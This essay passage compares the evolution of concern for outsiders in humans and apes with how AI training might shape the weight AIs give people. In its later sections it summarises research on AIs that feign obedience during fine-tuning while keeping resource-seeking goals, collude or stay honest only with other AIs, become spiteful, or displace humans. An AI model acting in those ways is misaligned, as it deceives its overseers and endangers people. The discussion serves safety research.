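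*The founder sociality hypothesis* proposes that part of the difference may also come from the early ancestors of bonobos that crossed the Congo River. Learning could contribute too, as the psychologist Shinya Yamamoto suggested to Science News, because communities may pass sociable habits from one generation to the next.

Bonobos show that cooperation within a group doesn't always come with lethal hostility toward neighbours. But they may have inherited that cooperation from ancestors that fought their neighbours, so they aren't evidence that it can evolve without conflict. Chimpanzees and bonobos also differ in party size, female power and history, so comparing the two species can't identify which of these caused the difference in hostility. Comparing communities of the same species removes some of these differences, but Lemoine and colleagues still could not tell whether cohesion reduces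 killing or a lower risk of being killed encourages cohesion.

Humans are as closely related to chimpanzees as to bonobos, so kinship gives no reason to prefer either as a model of our ancestors. Joan Silk, an anthropologist quoted in AFP's *Good neighbors* (2023), warns against relying on bonobos alone. Chimpanzees resemble humans more than bonobos do in some ways. They hunt and use tools more often, and their males form strong bonds and support each other in fights.

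## Human concern that reaches past the group

Many people give to strangers abroad, and taxpayers in many countries support severely disabled people who will never be able to repay them. If selection among competing groups had fixed whom people can care about, concern for outsiders would be rare or would turn out to be self-interest. Such wide concern is the main counterexample to the idea that a value's origin determines how far it extends.

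### How many people treat outsiders as equals

Böhm and colleagues pooled 2,156 measurements from their five studies of how much people would give up for an insider and how they divided money between an insider and an outsider. Most of the measurements fell into four categories:

| | Universalist | Weakly parochial |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 43% | 14% |
| Selfish | 8% | 29% |

Three quarters of the prosocial measurements in the table were universalist, compared with about a fifth of the selfish ones. People who would make sacrifices for insiders therefore usually gave outsiders the same weight.

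However, none of these choices made participants weigh their own money against an outsider's. Böhm and colleagues inferred that someone who would pay to help an insider and values an outsider equally would also pay to help the outsider. In Belfast, where the money was real, about half the people asked gave to the other community's school. In addition, most of Böhm and colleagues' participants were German or American, and some of the outsiders belonged to groups that the participants had little conflict with.

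*Universalism*, by the economists Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), reports on a much broader sample of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing 1,000 dollars, or a local equivalent, between two people with the same standard of living. In two questions, one recipient was a stranger from the giver's country and the other was closer to the giver, such as a relative, a friend or someone of the same religion. In a third, one recipient was from the giver's country and the other could come from anywhere in the world.

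Half of the decisions were equal splits, and in 15 percent the closer person got everything. About 26 percent of people split the money equally every time. On average, the more distant person got 37 percent. To convert splits into weights, Cappelen and colleagues assume that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. On that assumption, someone who gives the more distant person 37 percent puts 37/63, or about 0.6, times as much weight on that person as on the closer one.

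This ratio doesn't show how large either weight is, because even a completely selfish person can split imaginary money equally. People who split equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave the insider everything, so the answers are weakly connected with behaviour. The task may also understate universalism. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene, in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, argue that in an earlier American version some people may have given a compatriot more to equalise how much each recipient benefited.

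Interviewers asked half the respondents what would be morally right instead of what they would do. This wording lowered the insider's average share by only 0.6 percentage points, so many people who favour insiders apparently believe it is right to do so.

In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured family most. They favoured people of their own religion or ethnic group much less. Kin selection can explain partiality toward family without war between groups, so much of this unequal treatment is not evidence for Choi and Bowles's account.

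The stranger's average share ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. The Nyangatom, who also live in Ethiopia, are largely parochial, but in their case the outsider was an enemy rather than an unspecified stranger. A national average can't show how people treat every kind of outsider. Differences between countries explained only 8.4 percent of the variation in universalism between individuals, although some of the rest must be measurement error.

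### Kinship, religion and democracy

Several researchers have tried to explain the differences between countries by how people organised work and family in the past. Benjamin Enke, Jonathan Schulz and Joseph Henrich, among others, have argued that tight extended families narrow people's concern. Teaching children to put relatives first is useful when people mostly work and trade with relatives, but treating everyone alike becomes more useful as they rely more on people outside the family. Schulz and Henrich add that the Western Church widened concern by helping to break up extended families. Other researchers have made a similar argument about irrigation, because neighbours must cooperate closely to maintain large canals.

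Cappelen and colleagues compared these factors with universalism across countries:

| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | With income held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship in the past | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Reliance on irrigation in the past | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |

All five correlations have the expected sign, although those for kinship and democracy could be due to chance unless income is held constant. But the Church's history doesn't fit the ranking of countries very well. Ethiopia, Zambia and Nigeria had the highest scores, while Germany and France were in the lower half. Christian countries may be more universalist for reasons unrelated to medieval family policy.

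The evidence on democracy is stronger because it includes comparisons within countries. Young people have spent more of their lives under democracy than old people in some countries and less in others, so Cappelen and colleagues could separate experience of democracy from age. Holding age and country constant, they found that people with more experience of democracy were more universalist. Among migrants living in the same country, those from more democratic countries were also more universalist. This suggests that institutions can change the scope of people's concern within a lifetime.

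The result for age groups depends, though, on how one treats the answers of the about 7 percent of respondents who consistently favoured the more distant person. Most commonly, they gave that person everything. Across the whole survey, among people who gave strangers more than half, those who gave more were less likely to have helped a stranger. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these answers had been recorded or understood the wrong way round, and reversed the consistent ones. Without this correction, a few extreme values make the effect of democracy statistically insignificant. They also had not included this analysis in their preregistered plan.

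### Reasoning

Perhaps people care about outsiders because reasoning led them to. The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (2011, first published in 1981) that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect relatives and community members, and developed into a consciously chosen ethic. People who justify their conduct to their group have to give reasons that don't depend on the benefit going to themselves. It is then hard to see why those reasons should depend on the benefit going to their group. On his account, this reasoning leads people to give equal weight to everyone's interests.

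In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), Singer describes asking students whether they would be obliged to rescue a child from a shallow pond if it meant getting their clothes muddy and missing a class. They all say yes. It is harder to say why a child in equal danger far away should matter less.

Darwin similarly thought that once sympathy had spread to every member of a nation, "only an artificial barrier" kept it from spreading to everyone. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, accept that reasoning matters but say it can't fully explain why moralities became inclusive. People could reason long before that happened. Societies differ greatly in whom they include, but there is no sign that their members differ in the capacity to reason. People also use reasoning to exclude others. In the segregated American South, some white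 people who met an obviously intelligent Black person kept their belief in Black inferiority by supposing that the person had white ancestors.

The survey gives some support to this criticism. Cappelen and colleagues predicted that people with a college degree would be more universalist. This held in rich Western countries, but graduates in low- and middle-income countries tended to be less universalist, and in rich countries outside the West there was no clear difference. A degree is a poor measure of moral reasoning, but if education widened concern by itself, the effect should at least have the same direction everywhere.

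Reasoning probably has more influence when it removes a false belief that exclusion depends on. In Buchanan and Powell's example, abolitionists arranged for freed slaves to speak in public, where audiences could see that they were as rational as anyone else. Buchanan and Powell call the underlying capacity open-ended normativity, the ability to examine and change the norms one follows, even to one's own disadvantage. This capacity explains how people can extend concern to outsiders, but not when they will.

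### Trade, and reciprocity that misfires

Trade gives people a reason to treat outsiders well. Buchanan and Powell cite experiments by Henrich and others with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money with a stranger and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to offer a fair share. But a proposer may be generous only to avoid a refusal, so these offers don't establish a positive γ. Similarly, agents in Gross and colleagues' simulations cooperated with outsiders because outsiders could reward them.

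The philosopher Philip Kitcher applies a similar argument to the whole world. He suggests that ignoring poor and oppressed people has become dangerous for everyone else, partly because modern technology makes it easier for those who are ignored to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell reply that the costs of global inequality fall mostly on the poor, and that rich countries suffer little for supporting it. Self-interest also can't explain why people accept limits on how they treat animals, which can't retaliate or bargain. Kitcher answers that domestication has brought animals into an expanded cooperative society. But a farmer who treats chickens badly can still sell their eggs, so cooperation gives him little reason to treat them better.

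Kindness to strangers might be a misfire, meaning an evolved response that occurs in a situation it didn't evolve for. Unrelated children raised together on Israeli kibbutzim rarely marry each other, probably because growing up together triggers an evolved aversion to incest. The habit of treating people as long-term partners might likewise extend to strangers, as a bird's habit of feeding its chicks extends to a young cuckoo.

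A mistaken expectation of repayment could explain kindness to a stranger who seems like an insider, but it explains kindness to clear outsiders less well. Even in Efferson and colleagues' anonymous, one-off game, players gave outsiders less. It also seems unlikely that such an expectation would lead people to pass laws protecting laboratory apes.

Empathy might misfire too, since photographs and television now bring distant suffering close. Buchanan and Powell point out that closeness is often not enough. In the Rwandan genocide, most victims died within arm's reach of their killers, who were often their neighbours. They conclude that misfiring can't explain the spread of inclusive morality, though they accept that empathy may be one of its preconditions. I think their position is more defensible, because empathy can motivate people to help, while beliefs and institutions help determine whom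 they empathise with.

### Safety and plenty

Buchanan and Powell base their own explanation on a comparison with water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it where there are no predators would be wasteful. Buchanan and Powell propose that people likewise become exclusive when they detect signs of threat from outsiders, such as violence, disease or competition for scarce resources. In safer surroundings, hostility would only deprive them of trade, marriages and allies. They think this response varies by degree, like a dial.

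On this account, inclusive morality is common and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of early human life. Escaping them isn't enough, because people also need a reason to cooperate with strangers, and customs or institutions that encourage it.

The evidence supports Buchanan and Powell's claim about threat better than their claim about plenty. The Belfast donations and Böhm and colleagues' study of how Americans perceive conflict both fit the claim about threat. But in Cappelen and colleagues' survey, richer countries were, if anything, less universalist (r = −0.24), and richer people within countries were slightly less universalist too. Buchanan and Powell also rely on research linking infectious disease to favouritism, though Romano and colleagues' 42-nation study found no such link.

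Income is only a rough guide to how safe people feel, and splitting imaginary money is narrower than recognising someone's rights. Buchanan and Powell also stress that falsely believing in a threat can have the same effect as facing a real one. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Researchers would need to measure how threatened people feel separately from how they treat outsiders, and show that the feeling came first.

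### How concern narrows again

If the scope of people's concern depends on perceived threat, it can narrow without any change in their genes, and political leaders can encourage this. Buchanan and Powell describe a teachers' manual from Nazi Germany that told schools to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades".

Propagandists also described Jews as a bacillus and Tutsis as cockroaches. Buchanan and Powell think that such language provokes an evolved fear of disease and makes the victims seem less than human. They add that propagandists would not need it if people felt no concern for human beings as such. These examples illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it, because people may join in mass violence out of obedience, greed or fear for their own lives.

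A mistaken fear can also become accurate. If one group arms itself because it wrongly thinks another is hostile, the other may see this as aggression and respond in kind. Buchanan and Powell suggest that evolution made such mistaken fears more likely, because trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, whereas avoiding a harmless one only meant a lost opportunity.

### Whether evolved psychology sets a limit

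Some writers think concern can't spread much further. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has written that love within groups, strengthened by similarity and a sense of shared fate, "may be the most we can accomplish". The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that we shouldn't expect people to be altruistic toward those who are physically and culturally distant, and that this limits what international institutions can ask of them.

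Buchanan and Powell call this view evoconservatism and distinguish four claims its supporters make: inclusive morality is only an aspiration, it cannot last, it has reached or will soon reach its limit, and attempts to extend it will meet resistance. Buchanan and Powell largely accept the last claim and reject the others. An evolved trait can be flexible, as in plants that have evolved to grow tall in a crowded forest and wide in an open field. Laws and customs can also lead people to treat strangers well even when they feel little sympathy for them.

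Buchanan and Powell also argue that a limit at the nation's borders would be hard to explain. Citizens of a modern state already support millions of people they will never meet, which goes far beyond anything a foraging band required. If concern could extend from a band to a nation, evolutionary theory gives no obvious reason why it should stop there. I find this convincing against a limit at national borders, but it doesn't show that concern has no limit.

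The survey shows that broad concern for others can be weak. Cappelen and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that the government should focus on helping the country's own poor rather than the poor elsewhere. Even among the most universalist respondents, the average answer lay between "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree". Many people who split imaginary money equally evidently don't want public money divided that way, perhaps because they think governments have special duties to their citizens.

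The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to their opponents. If inclusive morality needs favourable conditions, it may be unrealistic where it matters most. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a limit. A capacity that appears only in safe conditions may be of little use for predicting what people will do during a war or a famine, but it is still relevant to what selection made possible, because people can sometimes change the conditions.

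### A list of insiders or a flexible disposition

Selection could have limited concern by leaving people able to care only about relatives and members of their band. Or it could have made their concern for others depend on conditions, such as whether outsiders seem dangerous, whether they can return a favour, and whom parents and teachers count as part of the group.

As in Sober and Wilson's example, behaviour inside an isolated group can't distinguish these possibilities. Buchanan and Powell describe a scenario in which early humans lived in tiny family groups and helped everyone they met, who were nearly always relatives. Parochialism would have spread later, when groups grew larger and came into contact. Buchanan and Powell think it more likely that early humans already lived in distinct, competing groups, but argue that people would have ended up with a flexible disposition either way.

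A flexible disposition explains more easily than a fixed list why the same Americans are more parochial toward one group than another, and why concern should widen with experience of democracy. It also fits the chimpanzees at Ngogo, which began killing former companions within a few years. But Buchanan and Powell note that favouritism toward insiders varies less between cultures than hostility to outsiders does. Selection may therefore have left people with a fairly stable tendency to favour insiders, while who counts as an insider, and how much everyone else matters, depends much more on the conditions in which people live.

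## Whether the evolutionary argument carries over to AI training

People's concern for outsiders depends partly on whether outsiders seem dangerous and whether they can return a favour. AI training may reproduce only some of these conditions. Most arguments about this treat AIs as the insiders and people as the outsiders, so γ is the weight an AI puts on people's welfare. Some researchers expect selection to leave γ at or near zero. Others think training differs too much from evolution for the comparison to be useful.

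### Natural selection among AIs

The best-known case for the first view is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three, because companies build many of them, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever does well.

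Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armies will keep developers from preventing it. Suppose one AI must never break the law and another must only avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so its users will tend to beat their competitors. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Favouring relatives counts too, so an AI that made sacrifices for other AIs and ignored people would be both selfish in this sense and a parochial altruist.

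Hendrycks then argues that several mechanisms that made people altruistic would not protect them from AIs. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, because ravens have little to offer them. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour each other, because they have far more in common with each other than with people. Once people no longer contributed, groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups, and competition between groups would make AIs ruthless toward outsiders, as chimpanzees are toward other troops.

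Hendrycks also does not rely on Singer's idea that reasoning widens concern. Relying on it would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AIs would act on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise happiness, for example, might replace people with machines that produce more happiness from the same space and energy.

The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks, because apes vary in how they treat their neighbours and several models that left out war produced neglect of outsiders but not hostility towards them. However, Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't require AIs to be hostile. If they controlled the land and energy that people depend on, they would be dangerous even if they were only indifferent to people (γ = 0).

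The argument about reciprocity depends on who decides which AIs survive. As long as people do, they can reward AIs that treat them well, just as outsiders rewarded universal cooperators in Gross and colleagues' simulations. *The selfish machine*, a response to Hendrycks, describes the common assumption that an AI's intelligence is separate from its survival and can therefore serve whatever goals people set. Hendrycks argues that people will gradually give up this control because those who do will get ahead of those who don't. His argument therefore applies most directly to AIs that people no longer choose, such as systems that copy and modify themselves.

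### Honest only with each other

AIs might also learn to cooperate with each other before anyone deploys them. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that developers may well build general-purpose AI by training many agents together, and that this would be one of the most dangerous ways to build it. Competition with other people may have made humans good at deception and manipulation, and competition with other agents could do the same for AIs.

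Readers pointed out that honesty arose among people too. One argued that it evolved because groups benefit when their members can make commitments that others believe. An AI that learns on its own among people is under no such pressure, but agents trained together might be. Another reader therefore suggested that AIs might become honest only with other AIs.

Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) explains why later training might leave earlier habits in place. Agents that compete for virtual food might learn to form coalitions, even though developers reward them only for food. Developers would then fine-tune the agents by training them briefly on real tasks. Suppose an agent has learned to amass resources, and developers fine-tune it to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. It could lose the old goal, or it could keep the goal and learn that obeying now will bring more resources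 later.

Ngo considers the second outcome more likely because it requires only one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that much longer training had reinforced. The developers would see a good chief executive either way. Loyalty to fellow agents could survive fine-tuning in the same way, although we can't infer from the argument how often it would.

### Cooperation without kindness

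Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that training would produce kindness even among agents that have to get along. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he replies to people who argue that it might, since actually caring about others is a reliable way to win their trust. One piece of evidence for their view is that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, apparently because people can often tell who is only pretending to care.

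Soares gives several reasons to doubt that the argument carries over to AI training. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making alliances easier, but a record of honesty or a mind that others can inspect might also make alliances easier. Human kindness also has many details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice. A mind that settled these details differently might end up with something we wouldn't recognise as kindness. Empathy may also depend on how human brains happen to work. If people use the same machinery to model others as to model themselves, imagining someone's pain can itself be painful. An AI built differently might respond differently to the same training.

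Reflection could also change an AI's values. Suppose an AI notices that it is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to people far away. Singer would expect someone who noticed this inconsistency to care more about distant people. Soares points out that the AI could also resolve it by ceasing to care about the person in front of it.

Most of these reasons are as much a reason to doubt that AIs will care about insiders as to doubt that they will care about outsiders. If reputation can replace kindness, agents trained in teams may not care about their teammates either, and may cooperate only when it benefits them. Hendrycks's points about kinship and groups suggest AIs with a positive α and a γ near zero, while Soares's suggest that both weights could be near zero. That difference would matter to other AIs, but not much to people.

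### How gradient descent differs from evolution

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from human evolution. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mainly about a predicted moment when AIs suddenly become much more capable and the methods that kept them safe stop working, but Pope's reasons are also relevant to values.

Evolution changes genes, and genes only set up a brain, which then learns on its own. Pope estimates that a brain making two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. When a person dies, everything their brain has learned is lost, except what other people have learned from them. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, instead adjusts the network's own parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. It adjusts them repeatedly,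 in whatever direction improves the network's score.

According to a summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could reward. Evolution could only produce desires, such as the desire for sex, that usually led to children. This may explain why it didn't make people want as many descendants as possible. AI developers can score the behaviour they want more directly, including how an AI treats outsiders.

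Pope compares evolution to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars from this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that if such a company had built the world's most functional cars, the explosions would be worth knowing about. In their exchange in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope answered that the two situations only look alike, because evolution isn't a human organisation and doesn't fail for the reasons organisations do.

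One reader later asked whether AIs that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer bring back the gap between a slow outer process and a much longer inner one. Another replied that developers can train a model on the reasoning itself, which evolution cannot do with an animal's experiences. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one chain to the next, whereas each animal has to start again.

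Pope has a good case against expecting AIs to inherit particular human or chimpanzee traits. But gradient descent, like natural selection, strengthens whatever raises the score. Under simplifying assumptions, repeated rounds of small mutations and selection move parameters in the same direction as gradient descent. If a score rewards neglect of outsiders, the differences Pope describes won't stop training from strengthening that neglect. Those differences also don't apply to competition between finished systems, which is central to Hendrycks's argument.

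### How much kindness AIs might keep

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, challenged Soares's confidence in a series of online exchanges. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to care so little about people that it would use their atoms for something else. As Christiano understood them, they saw about a 90 percent chance that an AI would give kindness less than a trillionth of the weight in its preferences. Christiano thinks humans, our one example of intelligent minds, give it more than a millionth. He argued that it would be surprising to be so sure that AIs will give it a million times less.

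An agent that values outsiders' gains at γ = 0.000001 times its own gives up one unit only if outsiders gain more than a million. That is very little concern, but an AI that controlled most of the world's resources might be able to spare people by giving up a tiny share of them. Christiano set aside the possibility of spite, which could easily outweigh such a small amount of kindness.

Another participant thought there was about a 90 percent chance that the AIs people build soon will have no kindness at all. Both sides were generalising from one species, humans. Human treatment of animals is not very reassuring, since few people are vegan, even though people do set up nature reserves.

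In a related discussion, people tried to measure how far human learning is from producing the kindness we would want in an AI. If one person in a thousand is kind enough, ten halvings of the population would single out that person. One sceptic thought that perhaps only one in a billion would reliably treat weaker beings well, which would still take only about 30 halvings. The difficulty for developers is selecting for kindness itself rather than the appearance of it.

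Developers first train language models to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which includes Singer's arguments and the Golden Rule as well as propaganda that dehumanises outsiders. A model can therefore produce anything from great kindness to cruelty, depending on the prompt. Further training to be helpful and harmless probably makes it kinder, while rewards for other goals could make it seek power. Pope expects a model's values to come much more from its data than from its architecture or the method that adjusts its parameters. But a model that can write eloquently about universal concern may still give no weight to outsiders' interests when its own reward is at stake.

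Human writing also includes evolutionary debunking arguments against some of our values. The reasoning is that natural selection produced a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, so we have lost our justification for it, though it may still be true. Philosophers have used such arguments against favouring one's own group or species. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what would happen if an AI took them seriously. It might give more weight to outsiders, but it might also discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family, or become unsure how much people count compared with AIs. They warn that an AI that first meets such arguments after training could change its values then, and they doubt that developers could hide the arguments from it for long.

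### Four kinds of selection

"Selection" in these debates can refer to several processes, and outsiders don't affect all of them in the same way.

| Process | What it selects | What carries over | When outsiders affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Individuals, and sometimes groups, that leave more offspring | Genes, and customs that the young learn | When they compete, trade or fight with insiders |
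| Evolutionary search | The variants of a policy that score best | The winners' parameters, with small changes | Only if the task includes them or variants can affect each other |
| Reinforcement learning | Actions that lead to high reward | The adjusted parameters of the same policy | Only if the environment or the reward includes them |
| Market competition | Systems that customers keep and rivals copy | Designs, data and training methods | Always if they are customers, otherwise through laws, reputation or sales |

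Early humans could not avoid having neighbours, but in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning the developer decides whether an agent has any. Ordinary reinforcement learning also adjusts a single policy, so it contains no families or tribes whose survival depends on beating one another.

Market competition acts on AIs that developers have already trained. Customers aren't an AI's kin, but they can decide whether to keep it, which favours AIs that serve them well or merely seem to. Hendrycks worries about AIs that only seem to serve customers well, since an AI that tells people what they want to hear may sell better than one that tells them the truth. Someone who lives next to a data centre and never buys anything from its owner has much less influence over which AIs are kept.

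### When harming a rival pays

How developers calculate the score can matter as much as who is present. As an invented example, suppose a team of AIs can take an action that loses it 1 point and loses a rival team 3. If developers score each team by its own points, the action lowers the team's score by 1, so selection works against the action. If they score each team by its lead over its rival, the action raises the team's score by 2 (−1 + 3), so selection favours it.

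The effect reverses if developers give each team the two teams' combined points. The table also shows an action that lowers the team's score by 1 point and raises the rival's by 3.

| How developers score a team | Pay 1 to cost the rival 3 | Pay 1 to give the rival 3 | Behaves as if γ were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own points | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Its own points minus the rival's | +2 | −4 | −1 |
| Both teams' points added together | −4 | +2 | 1 |

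Relative scoring gives a team less reason to harm a rival when it has many rivals. If a team with ten rivals loses 1 point by taking 3 points from one of them, its rivals lose an average of 0.3 points, so the team loses 0.7 points relative to their average. Harming a rival can still help if that rival is the only one keeping the team from first place.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), explain how such pressures might produce spite as a value, which they define as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. If developers keep only the agent with the highest score, an agent improves its chances by lowering the others' scores. It might then come to want to harm others because that desire usually leads to the winning action.

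Spite could also develop if opponents give in to an agent that would accept heavy losses to punish them. An AI that imitates people may copy those who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. A limited tendency to punish might also spread to situations where it serves no purpose. Macé and colleagues suggest that spite toward outsiders in particular could come from training in which agents belong to groups and either compete for scarce resources or depend on how their group ranks against others.

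They suggest scoring agents on their own performance, rewarding them for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games. They aren't confident that this would work, because it's unclear how the goals an AI picks up early in training affect its final goals.

A score that rewards harm also doesn't necessarily create a negative γ. A team with γ = 0 may harm its rival only because doing so raises its own reward, and stop when the scoring changes. As in the experiments with people, offering the team an equally rewarding action that harms nobody would help to show whether its γ is zero or negative.

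### Ranking answers that cannot affect each other

Relative scoring creates rivalry only if the competitors can affect one another. In one common form of reinforcement learning for language models, a program has the model write several answers to the same question, scores them, and makes answers like the above-average ones more likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so the program reinforces the first. That answer's lead over the average would have been smaller if the others had scored higher, but it could not make them worse, because the model wrote each one separately.

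In the earlier example, the action would now lower the score by 1 point under either kind of scoring, because it could not take 3 points from anyone. The answers also don't belong to rival lineages, because the program uses all of them to adjust the same model.

When breeders selected the best layers, they got hens that pecked their neighbours, but only because the hens shared a coop. A hen caged alone can improve its rank as a layer only by laying more eggs.

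Copies of a language model could become rivals, like birds sharing a coop, if one can delete another's work in a shared folder or if they compete for limited computing time. Rivalry could also arise if a grader reads all the answers together and an answer can win by disparaging the others. Games in which AIs play against each other also create rivalry.

### If outsiders never appear in training

If outsiders never appear in training, selection doesn't directly raise or lower γ. If no action changes an outsider's payoff, agents with γ at 0.5, 0 or −0.5 make the same choices and get the same score.

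This doesn't mean γ will be zero, since it could drift or change as a side effect of selection for something else. Much depends on how an AI identifies its teammates. It would help the first outsider it met if it had learned to help whoever is present, but not if it had learned to look for its team's badge. Before a language model is trained without outsiders, human text may already have influenced how it treats them.

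Macé and colleagues describe a similar problem with punishment. If agents always cooperate because the penalty for cheating is severe, they never have to carry it out, so training does nothing to make it less excessive.

### Adding outsiders on purpose

Developers could deliberately include outsiders in training. Ngo's essay series *Shaping safer goals* proposes changes to the training environment that might affect the goals agents develop. He suggests that people would probably be more broadly altruistic today if they had evolved while frequently cooperating with many other species.

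Most of Ngo's proposals aim to make agents obey people rather than care about them. In *Multi-agent safety*, he suggests putting human instructions into the simulated world and giving agents large rewards for following them. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that they learn to value obedience itself. Another essay in the series describes a planner that knows the task and a worker that receives only short commands from it. Both get the same reward. Each worker would train with many planners, so that it doesn't learn to obey just one.

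Obedience can be limited in scope too. Ngo worries that agents might learn to obey many kinds of artificial agents but not people, who are very different. He would therefore include real people in some of the training, but he expects this to be too expensive to do often.

Some readers also objected that an agent might follow instructions only to survive, since disobedience is fatal in the simulation, and stop once it is outside. Ngo replied that the instructions could begin perhaps a fifth of the way through training, when other motives have had less time to take hold, but agreed that the concern was real. He calls all of these ideas "speculative brainstorming".

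## Artificial agents selected for, or set to work in, competing groups

Experiments with artificial agents can test parts of these arguments. Some experiments change the agents themselves through training or selection, so a disposition formed in one setting could persist in another. Others change only the agents' instructions, which shows how a finished system responds to rivalry but not what values rivalry would produce over many rounds of selection.

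### Evolving a concern for others' rewards

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment with selection at the AI company DeepMind. The researchers trained a population of 50 agents that played two simple video games, five agents at a time. Both games are social dilemmas in which an agent gets a point for each apple it picks. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples are nearby, so agents that pick everything quickly destroy the orchard.

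Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and some also had a reward network. This second network was tiny, with only two hidden units. It took the points that each of the five players had recently scored and turned them into an extra reward:

total reward = own points + u(recent points of all five players)

If u rises when the others score, the agent learns to act as if α were positive. If u is zero, it learns to maximise its own points. The policy networks learned during the games through reinforcement learning. A slower evolutionary process, rather than a person, shaped u by copying successful networks and making small random changes to the reward networks.

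Wang and colleagues compared two ways of selecting reward networks. In the first, each agent had its own reward network, and selection favoured agents that scored many points themselves. In the second, all five players in a game shared a reward network drawn from a separate population. Selection favoured policy networks whose own player scored many points, and reward networks whose five players scored many points in total.

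| Reward network | Partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | random | about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, for all five players together |
| One per agent | random | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | cooperative agents play with each other | very high in both games |
| Shared by all five | random | equally high |

The shared networks also performed as well as a reward that other researchers had hand-designed to make agents dislike inequality. Sorting agents by how cooperative they were did not help without a reward network.

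Price's equation helps to explain these results. When agents with different reward networks are grouped at random, those that clean the river score lower than those that don't, and the differences between groups are too small to make up for this. When all five players share a reward network, reward networks vary only between groups, so selection within groups cannot act on them.

In Cleanup, the evolved network mostly rewarded an agent when the others scored. In Harvest, the pattern of rewards was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to keep each other from picking too much. Evolution had therefore produced a concern for other players, but nothing in the experiment selected for limiting that concern. Partners came at random from one population, and groups never met, competing only to have their reward networks copied. Wang and colleagues found that the first layer's weights were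 positive but otherwise arbitrary, which they attributed to the random choice of partners. As in Sober and Wilson's example, selection between groups favoured altruism, but there were no outsiders for the altruists to help or turn away.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Later researchers found that agents can learn to cooperate even if their rewards don't make them care about each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) distinguish naive agents, which adjust to whatever is rewarded at the moment, from learning-aware agents, which take into account that their partners are learning too and can use this to their own advantage.

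In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, which means making cooperation the naive player's best option while keeping the larger share of the gains. When two extorters play each other, each pushes the other toward cooperation, and both end up cooperating.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with much simpler training. Their agents played 100-round games, half against other learning agents and half against simple programs. Each program had its own fixed probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents did not know which opponent they were facing, so they learned to work it out during the game and adapt.

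This adaptability made them vulnerable. When Weis and colleagues stopped one such agent from learning between games and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When two extorters trained against each other, they became more cooperative. In the full mixture of opponents, the learning agents settled into stable cooperation. But when the researchers removed the simple programs, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting.

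Each of these agents is trying to maximise its own score, which corresponds to α = γ = 0, and they cooperate because doing so raises that score. The agent that could no longer learn between games shows what may happen to a partner that can't resist. Weis and colleagues did not divide their agents into groups, so their results don't show whether agents would cooperate only with members of their own group.

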